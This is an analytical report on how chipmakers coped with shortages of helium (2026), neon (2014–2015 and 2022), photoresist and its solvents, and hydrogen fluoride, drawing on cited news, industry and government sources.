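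GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips, gave the clearest figure for the cost. Its finance chief, Sam Franklin, expected the cost of securing supplies to lower its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026, or about 50 cents on every $100 of sales. Hutcheson presents this as a cost of the helium crisis, but Franklin was speaking of supplies in general, so the figure may include other materials.

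The evidence is thinner after July. At the end of that month Wang reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production disruptions from helium, though they could still have had small losses that nobody announced. In November Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. This is weak evidence because Hayes doesn't run or monitor fabs, but a large fab would have had difficulty hiding a stoppage from customers and investors. Smaller fabs such as Polar's in Minnesota could have lost some production while attracting much less attention.

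### Why the large chipmakers coped

Stored helium gave chipmakers time to find other supplies. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply chain specialist at Moody's, told Petroni and Orru that chip companies use about a quarter of the world's helium and that existing caverns held more than those companies use in a year. In 2025 the gas supplier Linde opened a cavern at Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet. Judging by QatarEnergy's figures, Qatar exports about 2.2 billion cubic feet a year, so the cavern, if full, would hold about 16 months of Qatari exports. Air Products, another large supplier, said it had kept serving customers by drawing on its own cavern at Beaumont.

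Long-term contracts helped some buyers, but how well a contract protects a buyer depends on the supplier's other sources. Force majeure can release a gas company from its delivery commitments, and one of Polar's suppliers did restrict deliveries. Petroni and Orru also mention recent agreements between Air Liquide and SK Hynix and between Air Products and Samsung. Samsung made its agreement in April, so the agreement can't explain how the company got through March.

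TSMC's recycling system recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. A fab that recovers 80% has to buy only a fifth as much, so a given stock lasts five times as long. At 90%, it lasts ten times as long. If a fab holds as much helium as its machines use in 30 days and loses 88% of its purchases, the stock lasts 34 days without recycling. If the fab recovers 85%, its purchases normally cover only 15% of what its machines use, so losing 88% of them leaves a shortfall of about 13% of that use. The stock then lasts about 227 days, or from early March to mid-October. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a fab that buys less helium may also store less, and it has less waste left to cut in an emergency.

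The United States replaced much of the missing supply. By Hutcheson's figures, the United States and Canada together produced 46% of the world's helium in 2025, while Qatar produced 33%. Intel and Micron already bought mostly American helium. By mid-July Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and other noble gases from the United States than from any other country, according to customs data that Wang analysed in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026).

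This switch helps explain how TSMC could be well protected even though Taiwan bought almost all its helium from Qatar. TSMC said in April that it had several suppliers in different regions. It is by far Taiwan's largest chipmaker, so much of the gas they delivered in 2025 must still have come from Qatar. But when Qatar stopped exporting, the large gas companies could send helium from elsewhere. Helium is also an element, so suppliers can purify gas from Texas to the same standard as gas from Qatar, and a change of source requires less testing than a new photoresist would.

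Chipmakers' remaining advantage was money. Quinn-Barabanov said that high helium prices barely deter chip companies and that they can outbid nearly all other users. Helium meets Marshall's conditions for a steep price rise and, unlike tungsten hexafluoride, has many users outside chipmaking who can give some up.

### Who had to use less?

If chipmakers keep all their helium, everyone else has to absorb the whole loss. Suppose the world normally uses 100 units, of which chipmakers use 25. A 30% cut leaves 70 units. Once chipmakers have taken their 25, the others have 45 instead of their usual 75, a reduction of 40%. In general,

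cut for other users = L / (1 − c)

where L is the share of world supply lost and c is the chipmakers' normal share. The table assumes that Qatar supplies 30% of the world's helium.

| Case | World supply lost | Cut for other users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lasting damage, 14% of Qatari exports | 4% | 6% |
| Qatar exports two-thirds of its normal amount | 10% | 13% |
| Qatar exports nothing, but stocks replace half | 15% | 20% |
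| Qatar exports nothing and stocks replace none of it | 30% | 40% |
| Qatar and other producers together lose half of world supply | 50% | 67% |

The 40% figure is an upper estimate for the 2026 shortage, because suppliers did draw on their caverns. Chipmakers use 25% of the world's helium supply each year, which equals ten months of Qatari production. If Quinn-Barabanov is right that the caverns held at least that much, they could in principle have replaced all of Qatar's helium from March through December. But suppliers can pump gas out only at a limited rate, and the Russian cavern was probably of little use to Western buyers.

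It isn't clear who did use less. Petroni and Orru say that chipmakers can outbid other users, but they don't name any that went without. Balloon sellers and university laboratories were among those who struggled to get helium in the shortages of 2019 and 2022, and they are the most likely to have struggled again. Balloon sellers can mix in another gas, and Hayes told Marketplace that laboratories and hospitals can re-engineer magnetic instruments to recycle their helium. These users could have adjusted in these ways, but that doesn't show that they made the cuts in 2026.

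### What a longer or wider cut could do

The caverns can't replace Qatar's output indefinitely, so a closure lasting well into a second year would be much harder to manage. Suppliers would have to refill the caverns while demand for chips was growing, and the United States no longer has a public reserve to draw on because the government sold the Federal Helium Reserve in 2024. Two years later, the Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, as St. John reported in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026).

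A wider cut could also force chipmakers to compete with users they can't easily outbid. Hospitals need helium for scanners, and rocket makers use it to pressurise fuel tanks. If half of the helium used outside chipmaking went to buyers who would pay almost any price, chipmakers could take only the other half, 37.5% of normal world supply, before running short themselves. Losing all of Qatar's output would come close to that limit. If half of world supply disappeared, chipmakers and these priority buyers, who together normally use 62.5% of it, would have to cut their use by an average of 20%.

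Governments may also block helium exports, whatever buyers offer. On 10 July, two days after the truce collapsed, China temporarily banned them. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took this as a sign that Beijing didn't expect the supply risk to ease quickly, and warned that the ban could tighten the market further. China imports most of the helium it uses, so the ban probably removed little gas from the world market. A similar ban by a large exporter would be far more serious, because foreign buyers couldn't get that country's helium at any price.

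For Asian chipmakers, that exporter is now the United States, which is the concentration risk that Wang described. If chipmakers kept their full supply, losing the 46% of the world's helium that comes from the United States and Canada would force other users to cut their use by about 61%, and by then the priority users would be bidding too. American supply is also clustered. Wyoming alone produces about 20% of the world's helium, according to Marketplace, and the Linde and Air Products caverns are both at Beaumont, near a coast that hurricanes often hit. Quinn-Barabanov argues that the United States has a strong interest in keeping chipmakers supplied. That makes a deliberate cut to TSMC or Samsung unlikely, but a storm could still interrupt their supply.

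## What did Russia's invasion of Ukraine do to the supply of neon?

Russia's invasion in February 2022 shut down the two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. South Korea's average import price for the gas was 28 times higher in 2022 than in 2021, but the large chipmakers kept producing, as they did four years later when they lost Qatari helium. Outbidding other users could help them less with neon than with helium, because chipmaking uses most of the world's neon. They had to use less or find someone who could make more. More could be made because large plants in several countries can capture neon from the air. Capturing helium that way would cost far too much.

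### What neon does in a fab

A deep ultraviolet scanner gets its light from an excimer laser. An electric discharge makes argon or krypton atoms pair up briefly with fluorine atoms, and each pair gives off ultraviolet light as it breaks apart. Argon fluoride produces a wavelength of 193 nanometres and krypton fluoride 248. These active gases make up only a few per cent of the mixture, which is about 96% neon. When two atoms join, a third has to carry off the surplus energy or they separate again. Neon does this without reacting with the fluorine, according to *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis*, by Cacouris and Rausa, two employees of the American laser maker Cymer. Using helium instead makes the laser much less efficient. The discharge also leaves waste products in the gas, so the laser regularly needs fresh mixture and fabs have to keep buying neon.

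EUV scanners don't need neon, because their light comes from a plasma made by firing a carbon dioxide laser at droplets of molten tin. But fabs still couldn't make leading-edge chips without neon, because they print many of the layers with deep ultraviolet light from lasers that use the gas.

### How neon purification came to Ukraine

Neon makes up only 0.0018% of air. To separate it, producers cool and compress air until its gases condense one after another. Only the largest air separation plants yield commercial quantities, and most of these are next to steelworks, which need a lot of oxygen, according to DeCarlo and Goodman's *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (2022). The plants produce a crude mixture of neon and helium that is about half neon. A separate plant then purifies the neon to 99.999% or better.

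Soviet planners expected to need neon for laser weapons against missiles and satellites, so they fitted all the larger air separation plants with equipment to capture it. *Edelgase* (Elsner, 2018), a study for Germany's mineral resources agency, reports that after the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states had far more neon than buyers wanted. Until 2012 the plants released most of their crude neon back into the air, and the wholesale price stayed at around 10 cents a litre.

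Ukrainian companies built an export business on this cheap gas. Iceblick, in Odesa, had about 70% of the world market in 2007. According to Elsner, its president left during a dispute with a new owner in late 2014 and founded Cryoin, also in Odesa. Ingas purified neon in Mariupol, and some of its crude gas came from the Russian steelworks at Magnitogorsk. Part of Ukraine's neon supply therefore depended on Russia well before the invasion.

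### How large was Ukraine's share?

The most quoted estimate is a Reuters calculation that Ingas and Cryoin supplied 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon. Cyprus Mail's *Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips* (2022) reports it, along with most of the figures behind it. Ingas made 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres of neon a month and sold about 75% of it to the chip industry, while Cryoin made 10,000 to 15,000. The market research firm Techcet estimated that chipmakers used about 540 tonnes in 2021, or roughly 600,000 cubic metres. If Cryoin sold everything to chipmakers, the two companies supplied between 43% and 60% of that, so Reuters' range is plausible but looks too narrow.

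Other estimates measure different quantities. Evertiq, an electronics news site, reported TrendForce's figure for capacity. The Joint Research Centre's *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a European Commission briefing, collects several more estimates. Asia Economy's *Despite the Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Impact on Korean Semiconductors is 'Minimal'* gives South Korea's imports.

| Ukraine's share | Of what | Source |
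|---|---|---|
| 45% to 54% | World chip-grade neon (Ingas and Cryoin only) | Reuters, in Cyprus Mail |
| About 50% | World neon supply | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| 40% to 70% | World neon production | Media reports cited by the Joint Research Centre |
| Nearly 70% | World neon capacity | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
| 10% | World output of all crude rare gases | Joint Research Centre |
| Up to 90% | US neon imports over the previous decade | DeCarlo and Goodman |
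| 23% | South Korea's neon imports in 2021 | Asia Economy |

The outlying 10% figure is not directly comparable with the others because it covers krypton and xenon as well as neon and counts gas before purification, much of which came from Russia and elsewhere. None of the world figures is very reliable. Elsner estimated that the world produced about 360 million litres of pure neon in 2017, whereas the combined output that Ingas and Cryoin reported in 2022 was 300 to 420 million litres a year. Either production had grown enormously or some of the numbers are wrong, and Elsner warns that the market is too small and secretive for the figures to be checked.

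Later estimates haven't settled the matter. *Noble gases and the shock of war*, published in the magazine of the optics society SPIE a year after the invasion, puts Ukraine's pre-war share at 50% to 70%. In February 2025, Opportimes' *World demand for neon* still reported, citing the World Trade Organization, that Ukraine met about half of world demand. It was probably repeating the pre-war estimate, since Ingas's home city had been under Russian occupation for almost three years.

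### The first shock, 2014 to 2015

The neon surplus ended in July 2014, four months after Russia annexed Crimea. Unrest in Ukraine closed an air separation plant that had produced 8% of the world's crude neon. Supply had already been shrinking since 2012 because Eastern European steelmakers were producing less and often left out the neon equipment when they replaced old oxygen plants. The new owner of Iceblick was also trying to charge extreme prices, and Silicon Semiconductor reported flooding around Odesa in September 2014. Elsner puts crude neon production in 2015 at 415 million litres and demand at 477 million, a shortfall of 13%. Some of that demand came from chipmakers that were building up stocks and bidding against one another.

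DeCarlo and Goodman write that neon prices reportedly rose by more than 600% after the occupation of Crimea. Spot prices may have jumped briefly in 2014, but their own table of Ukrainian rare gas exports suggests that the lasting increase came in 2015. The average export value was $52 per cubic metre in 2013, $51 in 2014 and $174 in 2015. Elsner reports that wholesale prices reached $3 a litre in 2015 and spot prices $5, or 30 to 50 times the old level. Fukuda, of the Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton, reports only about a sixfold rise, from $1,000 to $6,000 for a 6,000-litre bottle. Buyers with long-term contracts probably paid much less than those who bought on the spot market.

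Chipmakers faced cuts of at least 15% in their neon deliveries, and Japan was forecast to run out by the end of August 2015. The quickest relief came from reducing the lasers' gas use. Cymer had about 2,500 light sources in more than 150 fabs, and within several weeks it cut their gas use by about 30%, with some loss of efficiency. It then rewrote the software that decides when a laser needs fresh gas. Chipmakers would normally test such a change on a few machines for six to nine months, but Cymer and its customers tested this one on more than 40 machines in a dozen fabs and finished by July. The update was ready for everyone in early September and saved 50%. In December, according to Laser Focus World's *Cymer second-generation lithography lasers reduce neon consumption* (2015), the company announced a version that it expected to save up to 75%.

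Cymer estimated that its changes would eventually save more than 70 million litres a year. That exceeds Elsner's shortfall of 62 million litres, so one manufacturer's software could in principle have closed the gap. Gigaphoton offered similar savings and a programme to cut the time needed to qualify a new gas supplier from 6–12 months to as little as one month. Recovery may therefore be faster than normal qualification times suggest, because some of the usual delay is caution that a fab can give up when the alternative is stopping production.

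High prices also increased the supply of neon, which they couldn't do for Qatari helium. Plants in Russia and Ukraine that had been venting crude neon could sell it again, and China built new capacity. Elsner reports crude production of 720 million litres in 2017, although German companies in the market disputed the figures. By September 2017 the price had fallen to 8 cents a litre, lower than before the crisis, even though Techcet had predicted another shortage for the end of 2016, as reported in Semiconductor Digest's *Update on neon shortage 2016 highlighted at the Critical Materials Conference*.

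Cacouris and Rausa say that the industry avoided a disruption to chip production. Cymer had an interest in making that claim because it supplied the remedy, but a shutdown of Japan's fabs could not have gone unnoticed.

### The second shock, 2022

Neon was already expensive when Russia invaded. From September 2021 China had closed steelworks to reduce pollution before the Winter Olympics, and the Chinese price of neon quadrupled between October and late February. On 24 February Cryoin stopped production to protect its staff, so it could not fill orders for 13,000 cubic metres in March. Ingas also stopped, as Russian forces besieged Mariupol. The steelworks that supplied crude gas shut down too. Some Russian crude neon meant for purification in Ukraine escaped into the air because nobody had room to store it. In mid-2022 Russia announced limits on exports of rare gases.

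Neon prices in China rose tenfold in March, according to the Joint Research Centre. KED Global's *Samsung to use recycled neon gas in chip manufacturing* (2024) gives South Korea's average import price as $58 in 2021 and $1,612 in 2022. The newspaper calls these prices per litre, but the import volumes it lists match earlier customs figures in kilograms. Read as a price per kilogram, the 2022 figure is about $1.45 a litre, roughly half the 2015 peak reported by Elsner. The average fell to about $163 per kilogram in 2023.

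Chipmakers could afford neon even at its 2022 price. The 103 tonnes that South Korea imported in 2023 would have cost $166 million at that price, while the country exports more than $100 billion worth of chips a year. The danger was that there might be no neon to buy. Estimates of chipmakers' stocks ranged from one to 12 months. Techcet's president said that Intel, Samsung and TSMC might have enough for two months or more but that many other fabs did not. A fab with 60 days of stock that lost half its supply could have lasted 120 days, until late June. Starting neon production elsewhere would take nine months to two years, according to an executive at Supplyframe, a market intelligence company. On these figures, even the large fabs should have run short in the summer.

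Chipmakers apparently didn't lose production for lack of neon. SPIE's article describes higher costs and much extra work to secure supplies, but no lost output. Existing plants outside Ukraine must have filled much of the gap, and it helped that the Olympic restrictions on Chinese steelworks ended in March. South Korean chipmakers had also raised their stocks before the invasion. Demand for consumer electronics then slumped in the second half of 2022, and several memory makers cut production because they couldn't sell their chips. Those cuts reduced the need for neon and could have hidden small shortages at fabs already running below capacity.

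Krypton and xenon, which memory makers use in etching, were a smaller worry. South Korea got nearly half of its imports of each from Ukraine and Russia in 2021, but more than 100 air separation plants worldwide captured the gases in 2017, compared with about 25 for neon. Other buyers also had alternatives. Window makers, for instance, can fill double glazing with argon instead of krypton. Prices of both gases rose by about 50% after the invasion.

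### Did the first shock prepare buyers for the second?

The lasers are the best evidence for this explanation. Once a fab has installed software that reduces neon use, it has no reason to remove it when the price falls. Suppose that lithography accounted for three quarters of neon demand in 2022 and would have needed twice as much gas without the earlier savings. World demand would then have been 75% higher, and the half of supply that came from outside Ukraine would have met only 29% of it. This exaggerates the benefit, since producers would have built more capacity to serve a larger market. But the easiest savings had already been made by 2022. SPIE's article credits laser makers with reducing neon use by 25% to 70%, the same range that the Joint Research Centre gives for the savings after 2015, so it probably describes the earlier work.

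Buyers did much less to change suppliers. Some diversified, and the scanner maker ASML reportedly got only 20% of its neon from Russia and Ukraine by 2022. But DeCarlo and Goodman found that nearly all the chip-grade neon imported by the United States still came from Ukraine. Neon cost 8 cents a litre, so few companies had a reason to pay for a second source.

South Korea's record is similarly mixed. Earlier attempts to produce neon there relied on foreign technology and eventually stopped, according to Asia Economy's *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology for Semiconductor Rare Gas*. The steelmaker POSCO tried again only in late 2019. By then the neon shortage was long over, but Japan had just restricted exports of other chipmaking materials to South Korea, which may have been the stronger motive. POSCO finished its plant in January 2022, weeks before the invasion.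 The plant could make 22,000 cubic metres a year, about 16% of Korean demand, according to Asia Economy's *POSCO Achieves Domestic Production of Rare Semiconductor Gas 'Neon' Through Joint Development*. SK Hynix began using Korean neon in April and was meeting 40% of its needs with it by October. The company had started looking for a domestic source in advance because of tension in the producing regions, according to Han's *SK Hynix Achieves Domestic Production of Essential Semiconductor Material 'Neon Gas'*.

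The first shock left the industry with more efficient lasers and more producers outside Ukraine, but most of the planned replacement of Ukrainian neon came late or not at all.

### Has the risk moved to China?

South Korea has come to depend largely on China for neon, although the figure that seems to show this mostly covers other gases. KED Global's *Korea's heavy dependence on China for raw materials deepens* (2023) reports that China's share of South Korean krypton, neon and xenon imports rose from 16.7% at the end of 2021 to 68.1% in the first seven months of 2023. Those imports were worth $135.4 million. South Korea spent only $16.8 million on neon in all of 2023, so neon made up at most an eighth of the total.

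The shift to Chinese neon began before the invasion. In 2017 South Korea bought 47% of its imported neon from the United States, 30% from Ukraine and 24% from China. By 2019 to 2021 China was the largest supplier, and the loss of Ukrainian gas probably increased its share. China also had about half of the world's neon purification plants before the war, according to the Joint Research Centre.

Recycling and local production reduce the biggest buyers' exposure. Samsung planned to meet 75% of its neon needs for lithography with recycled gas from 2025, which would make a given stock last four times as long if deliveries stopped. SK Hynix aimed to use only Korean neon by the end of 2024, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix hikes use of locally produced neon gas for chip manufacture*. In November 2024 a POSCO joint venture began building another rare gas plant at Gwangyang. According to Asia Economy's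 *POSCO Jungtai Launches Localization of High-Purity Rare Gases*, a Chinese company owns 24.9% of the venture, but an export ban couldn't stop gas already in South Korea.

Smaller fabs without recycling or a domestic supplier remain more exposed. China could cause them trouble even without banning exports, since closing its steelworks before the Olympics raised prices several times over. Europe could eventually provide another source. The Joint Research Centre calculates that 40% of the EU's suitable steelmaking capacity has no link to rare gas production. But adding neon equipment would take one to three years, and steelmakers are unlikely to pay for it while neon is cheap.

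## What happens when photoresist or its raw materials run short?

Photoresist is much harder for a fab to replace than an element such as helium or neon, because each resist has its own recipe and two products sold for the same job behave differently on the wafer. Resists also spoil within months, which limits stockpiles. Yet there is no clear evidence that Japan's export controls of 2019 or the naphtha shortage of 2026 reduced chip production. The best-documented loss came from a contaminated batch of resist in 2019, and the worst shortage seems to have hit Chinese fabs after an earthquake in 2021.

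### How a resist works

The main ingredients of an advanced resist are a polymer, a light-sensitive compound called a photoacid generator, and a solvent that keeps the mixture liquid, according to *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, a Mizuho Bank report (Murashige, 2023). A machine drops the liquid onto a spinning wafer, where it spreads into an even film. Light striking the film makes the generator release acid. The fab then bakes the wafer, and the acid breaks bonds in the polymer so that a developer can dissolve the exposed areas. Chemists call the material a chemically amplified resist because each acid molecule survives the reaction and breaks many more bonds, which gives a little light a large effect.

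EUV resists need this amplification most. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from a 193-nanometre laser, so the same dose of energy contains a fourteenth as many photons. If a small patch of resist receives N photons on average, the actual number typically varies by about 1/√N of that average. With a fourteenth as many photons, this relative variation is nearly four times larger, which makes the edges of the printed lines ragged.

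EUV light also releases acid less directly. The photon knocks an electron out of the polymer, and the electron collides several times before it triggers an acid generator some distance away, which blurs the pattern. Making the resist more sensitive also makes the lines rougher. Murashige describes a three-way trade-off between resolution, smoothness and sensitivity that suppliers find extremely hard to improve.

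A fab adjusts its light dose, baking and etching to suit one resist formulation. The fab and its resist supplier run hundreds of rounds of testing for each new manufacturing process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), the largest supplier, said a new resist takes up to two years to develop (Taipei Times, 2019). Once a fab approves a resist for a production line, it usually keeps using that resist for at least a year, according to SMM's *The supply of semiconductor photoresist is urgent*.

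### Who makes resists

A few companies supply most photoresist, but the resist for a particular layer of a chip often comes from only one supplier. Market shares don't show this single-source dependence.

| Suppliers | All resists | EUV resists |
|---|---|---|
| TOK | About 25% | Joint leader with JSR |
| JSR | About 25% | Joint leader with TOK |
| Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm | About 26% between them | Shin-Etsu is third |
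| TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu | At least 63% | Nearly 85% |
| The same three and Fujifilm | About 76% (2023) | 85% to 95% |
| All Japanese suppliers | Over 70% to about 80% | About 95% |

The 76% comes from DIGITIMES's *Strait of Hormuz disruption puts semiconductor supply chains at risk*, and the figures for JSR and the three EUV leaders come from Tom's Hardware. 田宮 (2025), in *世界シェア25％！ 東京応化工業が半導体｢EUVフォトレジスト｣で独走する理由*, gives TOK 25% of the world market. That probably refers to all resists, since TOK needs at least a quarter to rank ahead of JSR. The other individual shares are rough because they were calculated by subtraction. The 95% comes from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited in TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). The largest supplier outside Japan is the American company DuPont. Five companies, including DuPont,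 hold about 85% of the whole market, according to TrendForce.

### A contaminated batch and a damaged plant

On 19 January 2019 TSMC discovered that a batch of photoresist had contaminated wafers at its Fab 14B in Taiwan, but only after the wafers, made with its 12- and 16-nanometre processes, yielded fewer good chips than usual. The supplier had treated one component abnormally, which created a foreign polymer in the resist. TSMC (2019) estimated that scrapping the wafers would cut first-quarter revenue by about $550 million and gross margin by 2.6 percentage points. It expected to replace the wafers and recover the revenue in the second quarter. The lasting cost was a loss of NT$3.4 billion, or about $110 million, which it recorded in its annual report.

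TechPowerUp's *TSMC Revises Financial Outlook, Accounts for January Chemical Contamination and Lost Silicon* (2019) puts the number of affected wafers at 10,000 to 30,000, which looks too low. TSMC earned an average of about $3,400 per wafer that year. Even at twice that price, $550 million would be about 80,000 wafers, or 0.8% of the 10.1 million TSMC shipped in 2019. The company also said it scrapped more wafers than it first estimated.

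The accident explains why fabs are reluctant to rush a new resist into production during a shortage. A fab that runs out of resist loses production time but may still be able to use its unfinished wafers, whereas a bad resist can ruin weeks of work before anybody notices.

Two years later, an earthquake off Fukushima badly damaged a Shin-Etsu production line for krypton fluoride (KrF) resists, which fabs use for coarser layers. SMM reported that Chinese fabs faced a large shortage. According to TrendForce's article on the rumoured curbs, efficiency at SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, reportedly fell by around 20% when Shin-Etsu paused supplies in 2021. The figure is second-hand and "efficiency" may not mean output, but it is the best indication that a resist shortage can slow a large chipmaker. In 2021, as in 2026, chip demand was booming and resist makers had little spare capacity.

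### Japan's export controls of 2019

On 4 July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export resist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide (a film used in flexible displays) to South Korea. Exporters had previously used bulk licences that covered many shipments. Japan's government said South Korea was not properly preventing the resale of sensitive goods. News media mostly described the controls as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

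The controls covered much less resist than the headlines implied. Only EUV resists needed individual licences, whereas nearly all chip-grade hydrogen fluoride did, according to CISTEC's *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft* (2019). CISTEC, a Japanese export control association, was defending the measure, but Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024) puts the controlled resists at less than 1% of their trade category by quantity. South Koreans feared 90-day waits for licences, while CISTEC said 30 days was normal. Japan approved a resist export on 8 August, after slightly more than 30 days. The first reported approval for hydrogen fluoride bound for South Korea came on 29 August, after eight weeks.

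Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 83.7% between June and July, to 479 tonnes, according to The Japan Times (2019). Makioka and Zhang compared these exports with Japan's exports of other products and to other countries, and estimate a 96.8% fall in value for the third quarter. Yet South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed. China had already supplied 63% of them by value in 2018, compared with Japan's 32%. Imports from Taiwan and the United States rose after the controls.

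South Korea bought 88% of its imported photoresist from Japan in 2018. Imports from Japan dipped slightly and soon recovered, while the value of imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold. Most of that increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that expensive EUV resist had replaced cheaper grades. Samsung was reportedly buying EUV resist from a Belgian joint venture between JSR and Imec, a research institute. The venture was outside Japan's export controls, though JSR is a Japanese company.

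It isn't clear whether South Korean chip output fell. The quantity of chips exported fell in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory was weak that year, and Makioka and Zhang call the evidence "not conclusive". They also find that South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands almost stopped in the third quarter, and suggest that companies may have postponed purchases because they weren't sure they could get the chemicals. The weak memory market could explain this too. Japan allowed three-year bulk licences for some resists in December 2019 and returned all three materials to bulk licensing in March 2023, as METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023) records.

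South Korea made the most progress on producing its own hydrogen fluoride. In August 2019, Soulbrain, which supplies Samsung and SK Hynix, was already building a plant to match the purity of Japanese supplies, according to Taipei Times. Imports of the chemical from Japan were still low in 2021. Progress on photoresist was slower and mostly limited to older types. In November 2023, for example, DIGITIMES reported that SK Group's materials company had developed a KrF resist for flash memory.

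### Did Japan cut off China in late 2025?

In mid-November 2025, during the dispute over Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, Chinese social media users claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping photoresist to China. TrendForce's article points out that Canon and Nikon make lithography machines and that Mitsubishi Chemical supplies only a raw material for photoresist. Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* nevertheless took the naming of specific companies as a sign that the halt was real, though it acknowledged that neither the Japanese government nor any company had announced one.

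The Commercial Times had a more plausible version, in which Shin-Etsu and TOK had paused shipments of argon fluoride (ArF) resists, used for finer layers, to certain Chinese fabs. But it also said the two companies control about 80% of the world market, which can't be right if JSR has a quarter. Its industry sources said that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had restricted deliveries to smaller Chinese fabs, and that people mistook this for a government ban.

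The only point confirmed in 2025, therefore, was that Japan had announced no ban. In July 2026 the Taiwan edition of *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, repeated the rumour of a complete cut-off, still attributing it to market talk. The Japanese supply cut that James reported in August concerned packaging film, not resist. Unannounced delays to individual shipments remain possible, and outsiders would struggle to tell them from a supplier's ordinary rationing.

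A real ban would hurt China badly. According to the Commercial Times, China could meet only about 5% of its own demand for KrF resists and depended almost entirely on Japan for ArF resists. High-end resists have a shelf life of three to six months according to the newspaper, or six to 12 months according to a columnist quoted by Asia Times. Either way, a fab's stockpile wouldn't last the two years that a new resist can take to develop. China aimed to make 40% of its own resist by 2026, up from around 10% in 2024, but most of its progress has been in older types.

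### From naphtha to resist in 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 threatened resist production because resist solvents are made from crude oil. Refineries separate naphtha, a light liquid, from the crude. Petrochemical plants heat the naphtha until its molecules break into smaller ones, including propylene. Chemical companies turn propylene into propylene oxide, react that with methanol to make the solvent PGME, and convert some of the PGME into a second solvent, PGMEA. Resist makers dissolve their polymers and acid generators in these solvents, which account for most of a liquid resist's weight.

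Japan gets more than 40% of its naphtha from the Middle East. TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026) cites an April report by The Elec that the main Japanese resist makers had warned, or were about to warn, customers such as Samsung and SK Hynix of trouble obtaining raw materials. The solvents in photoresist are also used in thinners, anti-reflective coatings and the temporary adhesives for making HBM, so a shortage could have affected several materials at once. Suppliers could look for solvent in South Korea or China, but Samsung and SK Hynix would have to requalify each altered product, which typically takes about a year, and longer for leading-edge processes.

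The South China Morning Post, cited by TrendForce, estimated that stocks and partial substitution from the United States could support chip output for around six months. Asian chipmakers had been building up stocks since late 2025, according to DIGITIMES.

Resist makers could also outbid almost anyone for naphtha products. EUV resist costs $3,500 to $4,400 per kilogram, according to Makioka and Zhang, while the solvent in it normally costs a few dollars. A tenfold rise in the solvent's price would add only about 1% to the price of the resist. Japan makes several million tonnes of propylene a year, mostly for plastics, and chipmaking probably needs only about 1% of it. By the formula used for helium, if Japan lost 40% of its propylene and chipmaking kept its full share, other users, mainly plastics makers, would have to cut their use by 40.4%, barely more than if everyone shared the loss equally.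 The main risk was that a particular solvent plant would close, because spending more can't shorten requalification by much.

By summer the shortage had raised costs without stopping chip production. *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials* (Chiang, 2026) reported on 1 July that higher input costs were spreading but that there was no direct chip shortage yet. According to *Rising material costs and FOUP shortages threaten semiconductor supply chains* (Liu, 2026), an executive at Topco Scientific, a Taiwanese materials distributor, said in August that the war's effect on raw material prices was passing through the industry. The executive singled out a shortage of FOUPs, the sealed boxes that carry wafers around a fab.

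The six months of protection would have run out in September if counted from the closure of the strait, or in October if counted from the April warnings. Reports from the autumn describe strong sales and a tight market, not a stoppage. In November TOK raised its profit forecast for the second time that year and expected a third consecutive record, according to FACTA's *シェアトップ／快進撃続く「東京応化工業」揺さぶるJSRの「MOR」* (2026). Higher prices can raise profits even when volumes fall, but FACTA attributes TOK's success to AI demand, and without solvent TOK would have had little resist to sell.

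Resist supply was still tightening at the end of the year. JSR's delivery time had lengthened from about three months to four and might lengthen further in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *日本JSR光刻胶交货周期据悉从约三个月延长至四个月* (2026). The article gives no cause, but AI demand is at least as likely a cause as the war, since Wang (2026), in *AI chip complexity stretches electronic materials order windows to six months*, had already described a similar strain across electronic materials. A fab with three months of stock and a four-month wait for deliveries can't replace a spoiled batch in time unless it has other orders on the way.

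### From sulphur to hydrogen fluoride

The closure of the strait also made hydrogen fluoride more expensive. Refineries and gas plants in the Gulf remove sulphur from oil and gas and sell it to makers of sulphuric acid. Chemical companies react the acid with fluorspar:

CaF₂ + H₂SO₄ → 2HF + CaSO₄

Making a tonne of hydrogen fluoride takes about 2.5 tonnes of sulphuric acid, so the acid's price strongly affects production costs. Chinese sulphuric acid more than doubled in price to around 2,100 yuan a tonne by mid-April, and anhydrous hydrogen fluoride had risen by about 40% since January, according to Borecraft's *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China*, an AI-assisted blog post from May that summarises trade reports. The post also reports that the acid's share of production costs rose from roughly 30% to more than 50%. These figures are consistent, because if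 an input that makes up 30% of costs becomes 2.3 times as expensive, total costs rise by about 40% and the input's share reaches 50%.

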